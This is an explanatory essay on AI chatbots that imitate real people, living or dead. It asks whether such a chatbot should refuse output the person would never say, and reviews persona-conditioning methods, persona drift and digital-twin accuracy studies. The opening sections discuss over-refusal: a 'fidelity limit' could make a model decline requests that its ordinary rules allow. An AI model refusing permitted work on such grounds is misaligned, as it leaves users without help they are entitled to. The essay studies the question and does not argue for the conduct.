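# Should a model imitating a real person refuse what that person would never say?

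## Two kinds of limit on an imitation: general policy and the person's character

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write and speak as particular real people. Companies sell chatbots of living influencers to their fans, teaching tools let students ask historical figures questions, grieving families build chatbots from a dead relative's messages, and anyone with a general-purpose chatbot can ask it to edit a paragraph the way a favourite columnist would. These models already follow rules about what they may produce, whoever they are imitating. A further rule could require a model to withhold anything the person would never have said, even when its ordinary rules allow it.

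An invented case shows when the further rule would matter. Suppose a chemist and lifelong pacifist died in 1985. She turned down military grants, marched against nuclear weapons and left many lectures and letters. Her heirs license a company to run a chatbot that answers in her voice. A user asks it for three warm sentences about a weapons maker for the firm's anniversary brochure. The model's ordinary rules allow this, since the firm is lawful. The model would write the sentences as an anonymous copywriter, but the chemist would never have written them.

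An *imitation* is output in which a model speaks, writes or advises as a named real person, and the *person imitated* is that individual, living or dead. A fictional detective or a generic "experienced doctor" does not count, because there is no real person to misrepresent. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the narrower term "mimetic model" for an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and simulates that individual in new situations. An imitation can also come from an ordinary chatbot given a single line of instruction. *Persona conditioning* is developers' general term for making a model behave as a given person through prompts, documents the model retrieves as it answers, or training. A *digital twin* is a model built from one individual's data to answer as that individual would.

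*General policy* means the rules a model follows whoever it is imitating, such as those on dangerous or hateful content. It includes a rule against passing off AI speech as a genuine recording, because applying that rule takes no knowledge of any particular person. A *fidelity limit* is an additional limit that bars output because the person imitated would not say it. Applying it to the brochure requires knowing something about the scientist. The word "fidelity" follows McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who use it for how accurately a model matches its target's behaviour. Staying within the limit doesn't require full accuracy, though, and a dull, vague imitation of the scientist might never break it.

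The chatbot could refuse the brochure in two ways. In an *in-character refusal*, it declines in her voice, as she might have ("I spent forty years asking these people to find other work"). In an *out-of-character refusal*, it drops the imitation and declines as an AI system. *Over-refusal* means declining a request the model should have answered. Whether a fidelity limit applies here is in dispute, and if none does, both refusals are over-refusals.

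The heirs are involved because they are her *estate*, the heirs or company that hold a dead person's rights. Those rights may include the *right of publicity*, the legal right to control commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Lawyers call a realistic computer-made version of a voice or likeness a *digital replica*, though exact definitions vary by statute. A licence from the estate is not the scientist's own consent. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, sorts imitations by whether the person is living or dead and whether they agreed. An imitation of a dead person is a "legacy avatar" if they agreed beforehand and a "posthumous recreation" if they did not. The scientist's chatbot is a posthumous recreation, so nobody can settle the question of the brochure by looking up what she wanted from the chatbot.

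### The four combinations

General policy either allows a piece of output or forbids it, and the person either would or would not say it. For the scientist the four combinations might look like this:

| | She would say it | She would not say it |
|---|---|---|
| **General policy allows it** | An appeal for nuclear disarmament | Praise for the weapons maker |
| **General policy forbids it** | The synthesis of a nerve agent, which she taught so that students could recognise it | A tirade against an ethnic minority |

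A fidelity limit can change the output only in cases like the praise for the weapons maker, which general policy allows but she would never say. General policy already blocks the nerve-agent lecture and the tirade, whatever her character, and neither kind of limit blocks the appeal for disarmament. A fidelity limit only adds restrictions, so letting her character loosen general policy, for example by allowing the chatbot to give the nerve-agent lecture because the real woman gave it, would be a separate proposal.

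Blocking one kind of output can lead a chatbot to produce another kind that is also a problem. Kozlovski asked a chatbot imitating Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, what the Holocaust was. It called the Holocaust a tragedy and "something that we have worked hard to put behind us", which Kozlovski notes Himmler would likely never have said. General policy presumably forbids what he would have said. The chatbot's substitute complied with general policy but was out of character, which puts it in the same cell as the brochure. If a fidelity limit also applied, the chatbot could say very little about the Holocaust in Himmler's voice.

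### What "would never say" can mean

The phrase covers at least five claims, and they call for different responses from a model.

Sometimes "would never say" means only that the person could not have known about the thing. The scientist died in 1985 and would never have mentioned a smartphone. If the weapons maker was founded in 2010, then in this sense she would never have praised or condemned it. A limit on these grounds suits a re-enactment set in 1980. Anywhere else it would prevent the chatbot from discussing the present, and it is usually better to supply the facts she lacked and ask what she would have thought of them.

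The brochure case is different because the words contradict her values. In *Moral incapacity*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2010) discusses people who, we say, usually in praise, "could not" act in a certain way. He deals separately with the case where the act would never have occurred to the person, and he asks throughout whether the incapacity has to do with what sort of person they are. Unlike not knowing about smartphones, the scientist's inability to praise a weapons maker does have to do with what sort of person she was, since she could have known everything about the firm and still been unable to write the sentences. Williams adds that an incapacity of character is in itself neither favourable nor unfavourable. If Himmler was incapable of regretting the Holocaust, that was as much a part of his character as pacifism was of hers. A fidelity limit based on values therefore keeps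 the imitation accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to make the output kinder.

A person may also have a settled habit of not discussing certain subjects. Suppose the scientist never discussed her marriage with strangers. If the chatbot described it to one, it would be doing something she never did, even if the account was true, drawn from her letters, and consistent with all her opinions. She would have had plenty to say against missiles, but she would have changed the subject if a stranger asked about her marriage, so refusing in character is the accurate imitation.

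The complaint can be about wording alone. OpenAI's former video app Sora produced a clip of Martin Luther King Jr. swearing during a famous speech, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). A sentence can also state exactly what the scientist believed in words she would not have used. Rewording the sentence fixes that, while refusing outright would discard an answer she agreed with.

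The person might instead object to the buyer or the audience. The scientist admired good engineering, and in a seminar she might well have called one of the firm's gyroscopes a beautiful piece of work. She would not have said so in the firm's brochure, even though the sentence matches her opinion and sounds like her. A model will struggle with this meaning more than with the others, because a user who wants the compliment doesn't have to mention the brochure.

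### Why "never said" is not "would never say"

If the occasion matters that much, no fixed list of sentences can capture what a person would say. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of personalities, puts the point in a compact form. Over the long run, a faithful copy should match

P(response | history, context),

the probability of each possible response given what the person has lived through and the situation they are in. On this reading "she would never say it" means that the probability is close to zero in the situation at hand or, as a stronger claim, in every situation she could plausibly have met. "She never said it" is a claim about the record. It means that the words are missing from the finite sample of her remarks that somebody happened to keep.

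The sample of a person's words can omit things that person would likely have said. The scientist left no opinion on electric bicycles, but nothing about her suggests that she would have withheld one. Brunet goes further and calls it a category error to judge a long-running copy by whether it does what the original later did, because the original would not have done the same thing again. Brunet prefers to ask whether the copy is a credible version of how that person's life could have gone.

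A chatbot that answers new questions has to produce new sentences. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, an ethical analysis of chatbots of the dead, Spitale and Germani (2025) accept this as inevitable and see the possible wrong in new sentences that are inaccurate or out of character. They also mention a much stricter safeguard, which would limit an avatar to things drawn from the person's recorded words. StoryFile's interactive interviews, made from video recorded in advance, work roughly this way. Read literally, the stricter rule would stop the scientist's chatbot from answering any question that nobody asked her before 1985, including many she would have answered gladly.

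The record is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many chances she had to speak. If interviewers asked her about weapons research forty times and she never defended it, that is good evidence that she wouldn't. Her silence about electric bicycles isn't evidence if she had no occasion to discuss them. A single recorded remark doesn't prove that she would say the same again, since she may have praised a munitions chemist at his funeral, or as a joke. Brunet concedes that nobody can observe every response a person might give. Any estimate rests on a limited record and on the assumptions of whatever model fills the gaps.

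### Four kinds of imitation

How much an out-of-character sentence matters depends on what the audience takes it to be. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the idea of "the speaker" into separate roles, which *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) illustrates with a government statement. The press secretary who voices it is the animator, the speech writer who composed it is the author, and the head of state, who is socially responsible for what it says, is the principal. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for the study of conversation, instead defines the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. Both definitions normally fit the same person in a government statement, but in an imitation they can fit different people. The chatbot's sentences express the scientist's supposed beliefs, but she cannot answer for them, so responsibility falls on the company, on the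 user, or on nobody.

The gap is widest when someone presents the speech as the person's own. Spitale and Germani describe how the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting, showed an Arizona court in 2025 an AI-made video in which he gives his own victim impact statement and speaks forgivingly to his killer. They also report that the Chinese company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, deliver a speech months after his death. Audiences in such cases know, or can find out, that a computer produced the performance, but they may still believe the man would have said these things. An out-of-character line makes that belief false. The weapons maker's brochure is another such case if it attributes the three sentences to the scientist.

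Advice sold under a person's name is a slightly different case, because the customer is paying for a particular judgement or manner. Kozlovski notes that the influencer Caryn Marjorie's authorised chatbot charged fans up to a dollar a minute. The writing assistant Grammarly attached AI-written comments to the names of experts who had not agreed to it, as Newton, one of those experts, describes in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. A seller can disclaim any endorsement, but it uses the name because the name makes the advice worth more. If the advice is nothing like what the person would give, the seller has misrepresented the person and short-changed the customer.

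In open parody, the parodist is the principal, and the person imitated is only what Goffman called a figure, a character whose talk somebody else performs. A pacifist gushing about missiles may be the whole joke. It is funny because the real person would never say it, and a fidelity limit would forbid it for the same reason. This all depends on the audience knowing that it is parody. If someone posts a ten-second clip of the sketch without the title, the words are presented as the real person's own.

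Private rehearsal has no audience beyond the user. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who practises an interview dozens of times against a model of the interviewer, and they distinguish this use of a model, as preparation for a real meeting, from its use as a stand-in for the person. Suppose the weapons maker's recruiter tries out a pitch on a chatbot of a living pacifist before approaching her. A chatbot that responds warmly to the offer is useless to the recruiter, who needs to prepare for her refusal. In that setting a fidelity limit requires the same thing as ordinary accuracy, and an out-of-character answer mainly harms the recruiter, unless somebody publishes it, for example in a brochure.

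## How a model is made to imitate a particular person

The company that licensed the scientist's voice would probably start with a general-purpose language model, which a developer has trained on a large body of text to predict the next word and then trained again to behave as a helpful assistant. The first stage lets the model continue text in many voices, and the second gives it a default manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity in each. The roles differed mainly in how far this activity was from that of the default assistant. These roles were character types rather than real individuals, but an imitation of the scientist also has to move the model away from that default. Developers do this mainly by describing her in the prompt, retrieving her writings as the model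 answers, or training the model further on those writings.

### A written profile in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a description of the person at the start of the conversation, usually in instructions that the user doesn't see. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) told a model that it was Charles Darwin in Victorian England, around 1882. They described his cautious prose, listed the subjects he knew, ruled out DNA and all later science, and told the model never to break character.

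Profiles can be much longer. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a model imitate their lead author using a prompt of about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). His autobiography took up 3,300 tokens, notes on his writing habits 600 and his personality scores 400. Most of the rest was old messages. The instructions also banned bullet points and other formatting typical of an AI assistant.

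A model prompted to imitate someone combines the description in the prompt with what it learned in training. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, so the model learns nothing lasting about the person. Its training data includes Darwin's books but may include almost nothing about a little-known chemist. If her profile describes her only as a "lifelong pacifist", the model has to guess whether she would have defended a country's right to resist an invasion, based on what it learned about chemists and pacifists in general.

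Wellyanto and colleagues' system also shows how a detailed profile can go wrong. In 20 games, friends of the lead author chatted with him and the system at once, without knowing that one of them was an AI. They picked the real man in 13 games, which chance could explain. Some complained that the system overused his emojis. One friend called it incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the real man "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that their instruction to stay on topic discouraged disagreement. A fidelity limit depends on the model disagreeing with users, so such an instruction could accidentally weaken that limit.

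### Retrieval from the person's record

Retrieval adds the person's own words to the prompt. Developers split the record into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and pastes them into the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues used passages of 500 tokens and retrieved the 50 closest. The weights still don't change, but the model can draw on what the person wrote about the subject.

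A model imitating a real person has to guess when the record of that person's life and words doesn't cover a question. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a museum exhibit in which a life-sized Theodore Roosevelt answers visitors, using an archive of about 300,000 records. If a visitor asks about social media, one model looks for a historical parallel. It chooses the theme of reaching the people directly, picks one of 108 prepared stories about Roosevelt, and searches the archive for his use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit". A second model then answers in his voice that newspapers were his bully pulpit and that a citizen with a just cause can rouse the country.

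The evidence in that answer is real, but the opinion depends on which parallel the first model chose. Roosevelt also gave a speech in 1906 against journalists who reported nothing but filth. If the first model had chosen that speech, the exhibit might have condemned social media and cited equally good sources. The scientist's chatbot could go wrong in the same way if a question about the weapons maker retrieved her praise of its gyroscope but none of her speeches against the arms trade.

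Retrieved text may not be the person's own words. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a system that imitates a historical figure by searching 1,774 first-person "memories", which its developers derived from biographical texts and letters. A model that quotes one of these memories may be quoting a biographer's interpretation.

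### Fine-tuning on the person's words

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on material from or about one person. With private messages, each training example is a conversation up to some point, and the target is the reply the person really sent. Training adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. Developers often use a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds a small correction:

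new weights = W + BA,

where B and A are two much smaller tables, and training changes only these. The person's habits end up in the correction, and the model no longer needs a sample of their writing in the prompt.

A model trained on a person's writing seems to learn their style best. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun, along with questions about his views and exercises in rewriting plain sentences in his style. An automatic judge scored the model's match to his style on the rewriting task at 0.937, against 0.471 for GPT-4o, a much larger general model without this training. The two models tied at 3.214 out of 5 on whether their answers to questions reflected his ideas. Two human raters scored the trained model higher on ideas, 3.758 to 3.492, but this lead was small compared with the gain in style.

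An older experiment shows how convincing the imitation can be. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked 25 experts on his work to pick his real answer from a set that included four of the model's. The experts chose correctly only 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

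Developers who don't have enough of a person's words sometimes use another model to make them up. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned their Darwin on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) includes a prompt for generating whole conversations with Albert Einstein. A model trained on such text learns to imitate another model's portrayal of the person. If that portrayal were milder than the real person, the fine-tuned chatbot would be milder too, and nothing in its training data would reveal the mistake.

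### What a low probability means

All three methods produce a probability distribution over possible answers, from which the chatbot draws its reply:

answer ~ p(answer | question, profile).

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". "Profile" covers everything in the prompt about the person, including retrieved passages. Fine-tuning instead changes p. The formula resembles Brunet's, P(response | history, context), but Brunet's describes what the person would do and this one describes what the model will do. A developer might confuse the two and block the three sentences for the weapons maker if the model gives them a low probability under the scientist's profile.

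One problem is that every long answer has a low probability. The model writes one token at a time, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of thirty tokens has a probability of one half, the answer has a probability of about one in a billion, even if it says something the scientist said every week.

The model's training as a default assistant also affects the probability it assigns to a reply. Suppose the scientist was blunt and would have answered a foolish question with "Rubbish". The model assigns that word a low probability because its later training has made it unlikely to speak to users like that. It also assigns a low probability to the nerve-agent lecture, which she really gave, because general policy forbids it. But it may assign a high probability to polite praise for a lawful company, which is typical of an assistant, even though she would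 never have said it.

Models imitating people also tend to give typical answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) attributes this to training, which rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that different personas converged on similar answers in all eight models it tested. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated characters in groups of 40 each chose an answer separately. In 85% of the tests, the share choosing the most popular answer was more than 15 percentage points higher than the model estimated for the population when asked directly.

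Those experiments simulated populations, not named individuals, and the effect may be weaker for someone with a large public record. It should be strongest for people with thin profiles and unusual opinions. For example, a model that relies on the typical pacifist will underrate the most distinctive remarks of a pacifist who admired missile gyroscopes. More forceful instructions can make the problem worse. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that they often produce caricature. Even a detailed profile is incomplete if it treats character as fixed. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) draw on personality research showing that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people vary from one another.

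A comparison is more informative than the raw number. A developer can divide the probability of an answer with the profile by its probability without it:

p(answer | question, profile) / p(answer | question).

This removes much of the effect of length and of the assistant's habits, because both affect the top and bottom of the ratio. A ratio far below one means that the profile makes the answer much less likely. But the ratio could be low only because the wording is unlike hers, and it would stay near one if the profile left out her pacifism. So the ratio could be used to find answers to check against her record, but not to establish that she would never have given them. Digital twins have so far correlated only weakly with the people they imitate, at 0.20 in one set of studies that Wellyanto and colleagues cite.

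### Style against opinions

A chatbot can sound like the scientist and still get her opinions wrong. Two experiments with real people suggest that imitating how a person sounds and reproducing their opinions call for different methods.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages. In three-minute text chats, 114 judges who knew these people talked with either the real person or a model, then rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some chats were on general topics that mainly tested style, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, while others required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday. Some models were prompted with a sample of the person's chats and had a memory system that summarised years of messages and retrieved the relevant parts. Others were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B,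 a small model.

| Who was chatting | Judged human | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Small model, fine-tuned, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Small model, fine-tuned, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Claude was the best of the prompted models, which tended to sound too polished and too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning helped a much weaker model beat it. Adding memory then improved the ratings on personal topics and lowered them on general ones, though the drop was small enough to be noise. Shi and colleagues noticed that models with memory sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. However, their personal topics tested facts about a person's life, whereas the scientist refuses to praise a weapons maker out of conviction.

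*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did test opinions, but with only one volunteer, who provided ten years of messages. The volunteer and five imitations built on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 30 everyday questions and 30 questions about opinions. Seven friends then ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. Combinations of these methods did best overall, and fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61% of comparisons. The friends still ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real answers.

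The sample answers are a reason for some caution about the result for opinions. Asked to choose between big cities and small ones, the volunteer chose big cities without hesitation. The fine-tuned model replied as an assistant would, that both had their appeal, but the two imitations that used only retrieval or memory also hedged, and the friends ranked them lower still. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval model named action and fantasy, and the combination named science fiction. Retrieval had found a real mention of *The Lord of the Rings* in an old message, but such a mention doesn't establish what someone usually likes.

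Both experiments used models that are now old or small, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to current ones. But the difference between the methods makes sense, because a person's style appears in nearly every message they send, while their opinion on a given subject may appear in only two or three. Fine-tuning the scientist's chatbot without retrieval would therefore be risky. It could praise the weapons maker in a voice her colleagues recognised, and they would believe the praise more readily if the imitation was good.

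### Whether the imitation lasts

A limit that works on most replies can still fail over a conversation. If each reply has a 1% chance of saying something the scientist would never have said, and the chances are independent, a conversation of 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The chances are unlikely to stay at 1%, because each reply also depends on everything said so far. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the reply in round t as

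r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t),

where p is now the profile, h_{t−1} is the conversation up to that point and u_t is the user's latest message. The profile stays the same length while the conversation grows.

One study tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, so the results apply to real people only by analogy. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for help with tasks such as planning a trip. The imitations got worse in both, and faster when the user wanted help. Knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and the models drifted back towards the way they answered with no character at all. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default had fallen by 41%. The decline was smaller in larger models, but it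 still occurred.

This drift would matter to the scientist's chatbot, because writing brochure copy is a task. The chatbot might refuse to write the three warm sentences if they were the first request. After two hours of editing the firm's other marketing, it would act more like the ordinary assistant, which has no objection to weapons makers. It would probably follow general policy more reliably, because that policy is part of the default that the model drifts back to. In the experiment, the characters refused more of the dangerous requests as the conversations went on.

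Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly a model holds a persona's beliefs, using ten historical figures and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. They collected false claims that each persona would have believed, such as the Victorian idea that an invisible "aether" carries light. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's answers but hardly changed the probe's readings. Fine-tuning raised the readings for the personas' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's typical reading for false statements and 1 is its typical reading for true ones.

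The personas also abandoned these beliefs easily. Sturgeon and colleagues had the fine-tuned personas assert one of these claims and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The personas stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were both believed at the time and true. They often retracted it while staying in character. Pacifism isn't a factual error, so a model may have less reason to abandon it than to abandon the aether. If the model did abandon it, though, the user would see the scientist concede, in character, that the firm saves lives. A developer who wants a fidelity limit to last would have to test it against repeated pressure, because a model that refuses the first request may still give in later.

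Deeper training made the personas hold their beliefs more firmly. One method trained the model on a written account of each persona's outlook and then on descriptions of itself in character. These personas defended their false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe's readings moved further. Their rate of denying modern facts was also 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. That might suit a re-enactment, but the firmer beliefs would not be worth it in a chatbot that also has to answer questions about the present.

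A probe reading taken at the start of a conversation might not hold by the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed role-play conversations to a model, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. Within a few turns, the model's internal representations of true and false had reversed for statements on the conversation's topic but stayed stable for general science. Any long argument about the brochure would be about the scientist's pacifism, so a monitor that checked only unrelated facts could miss a similar reversal.

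Developers could repeat the profile at intervals, or retrieve her statements on weapons whenever the subject came up. They could also have a second model compare each draft reply with her record, without showing it the conversation that had led the first model away from her views. This check takes time, which matters when the imitation speaks aloud. Wang and colleagues designed their Roosevelt's safety checks never to delay his speech, and a fidelity check built the same way might catch a sentence only after a visitor had heard it.

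## How well models predict what a particular person would say

A fidelity limit requires a model that can identify what a person would not say. Most research on imitating real people tests a related ability, predicting what the person would say. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. It might fail to predict whether the scientist preferred trains to planes, yet correctly predict that she would never praise a weapons maker. Another model might get most of her everyday opinions right but her pacifism wrong.

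Researchers mostly test prediction on living volunteers, because they can ask the volunteer and the model the same question and compare the answers. Nobody can do this for a scientist who died in 1985, so any estimate of how well a model predicts her answers has to be based on how well the methods work for other people.

### Matching survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer first talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and views. To answer as one of these people, a language model received the whole interview and an instruction to imitate the person. The volunteers and their simulations then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later the volunteers answered them again, which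 showed how consistent they were with themselves. The headline result divides one kind of agreement by the other:

normalized accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

The 85% figure is how often the simulations matched the volunteers' answers, divided by how often the volunteers repeated their own earlier answers. As Brunet points out, it is not a raw agreement rate. The simulations got about 31% of the answers wrong.

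The volunteers themselves changed nearly one answer in five within two weeks, which also matters for a fidelity limit. For many ordinary opinions, it would be false to say that a person "would never" give the other answer, because they may well give it two weeks later.

In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added a baseline that predicts the most common answer to each question for every person.

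| Source of the answers | Share matching the volunteer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The volunteers themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who knew nothing about a volunteer could match almost six answers in ten by always guessing the most common answer. The interview added about ten percentage points, and the best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which volunteers matched their own earlier answers. The simulation therefore reflected real knowledge of individuals, though much less than a reader might infer from the "85%" figure.

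Models predicted people's answers almost as well with much less material. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the interview with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of talking, it fell to 68.7%. A model given a good summary of the scientist's life and views might therefore predict her survey answers almost as well as one given her collected letters.

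### Telling one person from another

A model can score well on such a test mainly by predicting what people in general think. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured how much personal data helps. They built digital twins from volunteers' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They preregistered all 19 studies, committing to their measures in advance.

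They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the volunteer's. If a volunteer answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. For each outcome they also calculated the correlation between the volunteers' answers and the twins', which measures whether volunteers who gave higher answers than other people had twins who did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the volunteers', and 0 would mean no relationship.

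| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014 over telling it nothing about the person, and the gain over giving it demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

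Peng and colleagues explain how a twin can improve on one measure and not the other. Suppose two similar people rate how little control they feel over their lives, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. The order is now right, but each answer is still off by one. A fidelity limit requires both the right order and accurate individual answers. A chatbot might correctly represent the scientist as less fond of weapons makers than most people and still have her write something mildly warm about one.

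Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated each one across all the questions for a single person. Some survey statements get more agreement than others from nearly everybody, so a model that predicts how people in general answer will do well on that measure. The correlation across people is a better guide to whether a model captures what is distinctive about the scientist.

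Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with several newer models. On 17 tasks, average accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. In about half the tasks, the correlations were no better than random answers would produce. The data came from the same pool of volunteers that Peng and colleagues used, so the study is better evidence that the result holds across models than that it holds across people. One task used a vaccine scenario to test whether people prefer the risks of doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but with five of the models, the twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. If that tendency to accept carried over to conversation, an imitation would agree to things that the person would have turned down.

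Peng and colleagues also identified five ways their twins differed from people. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues tested for versions of all five, using simulations that had both the interviews and the survey answers.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues' twins | Park and colleagues' simulations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Closer to the model's answers with no personal data than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the model's generic answer 64% |
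| Stereotyping | Closer to answers based on demographics than to the person's | Agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction |
| Representation bias | More accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people | Gaps by education and income no larger than in the volunteers' own consistency |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and of technology | Almost no lean to the left or right, a narrower test |
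| Hyper-rationality | Better informed and more strategic than people | No improvement in games played for real money |

Some of the distortions are therefore avoidable. A better model may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and never got the average correlation above 0.232. The questions differed too. Park and colleagues' best simulations were given the person's other answers to the General Social Survey when answering questions from it, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Three of the researchers behind the revised paper co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected its data.

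Another favourable result fits this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions held back from the same survey. The correlation across people reached 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. The twins did better with a record of the person's past answers than with a written summary of the person. The two studies used different countries, models and questions, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that models predict a person well on subjects close to the record and poorly on new ones. If so, the scientist's chatbot could be reliable on disarmament, which she discussed all her life, but little better than a stereotype on electric bicycles.

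### People far from the average

A fidelity limit matters most for people with unusual views, and models' tendency to give typical answers should do the most damage there too.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as each user. The test scores five traits, such as openness and extraversion, from 1 to 5. GPT-4's openness scores were off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. So GPT-4 seemed to have learned something about the users from their posts.

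This looks less impressive when compared with the results for models given no posts. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 on openness when they knew nothing about the user. Half of these users scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that assumed everyone was very open would usually be close. Consistent with this, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Across the traits, the models did best for people near the middle and often drifted towards average answers for the rest. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

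They also gave the models each user's true trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 turned these into consistent answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so part of the difficulty was working out a person's character from their posts. Adding more posts didn't reliably help. For the scientist, this suggests that a developer should state her pacifism and its limits in the profile rather than leave the model to infer them from many letters. The evidence is limited because the models were old and the users had written fewer than 900 words each on average.

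### Recognising a reply and writing one

A second model that checks the chatbot's drafts only has to recognise what fits the scientist, not imitate her. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills. In one task, a model read a person's earlier messages and chose that person's real reply from four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the other, the model wrote a reply, and a judging model decided whether this reply or one of the three wrong options suited the person best. Two parts of the test used real people, and the third used characters from novels.

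| Whose replies | Best score for choosing | Best score for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social media users | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Telegram users | 84.4% | 54.0% |
| Characters from novels | 90.2% | 53.4% |
| Best average over all three | 76.2% | 48.5% |

Models were better at recognising a person's reply than at producing one, which gives some support for using a separate checker. They did relatively well on opinions and relatively badly on tone and memory for personal details. On a sample of 50 questions about the Chinese users, GPT-5 chose correctly 60% of the time. Three human annotators averaged 64%, or 66% when their votes were combined, so the task was hard for people too.

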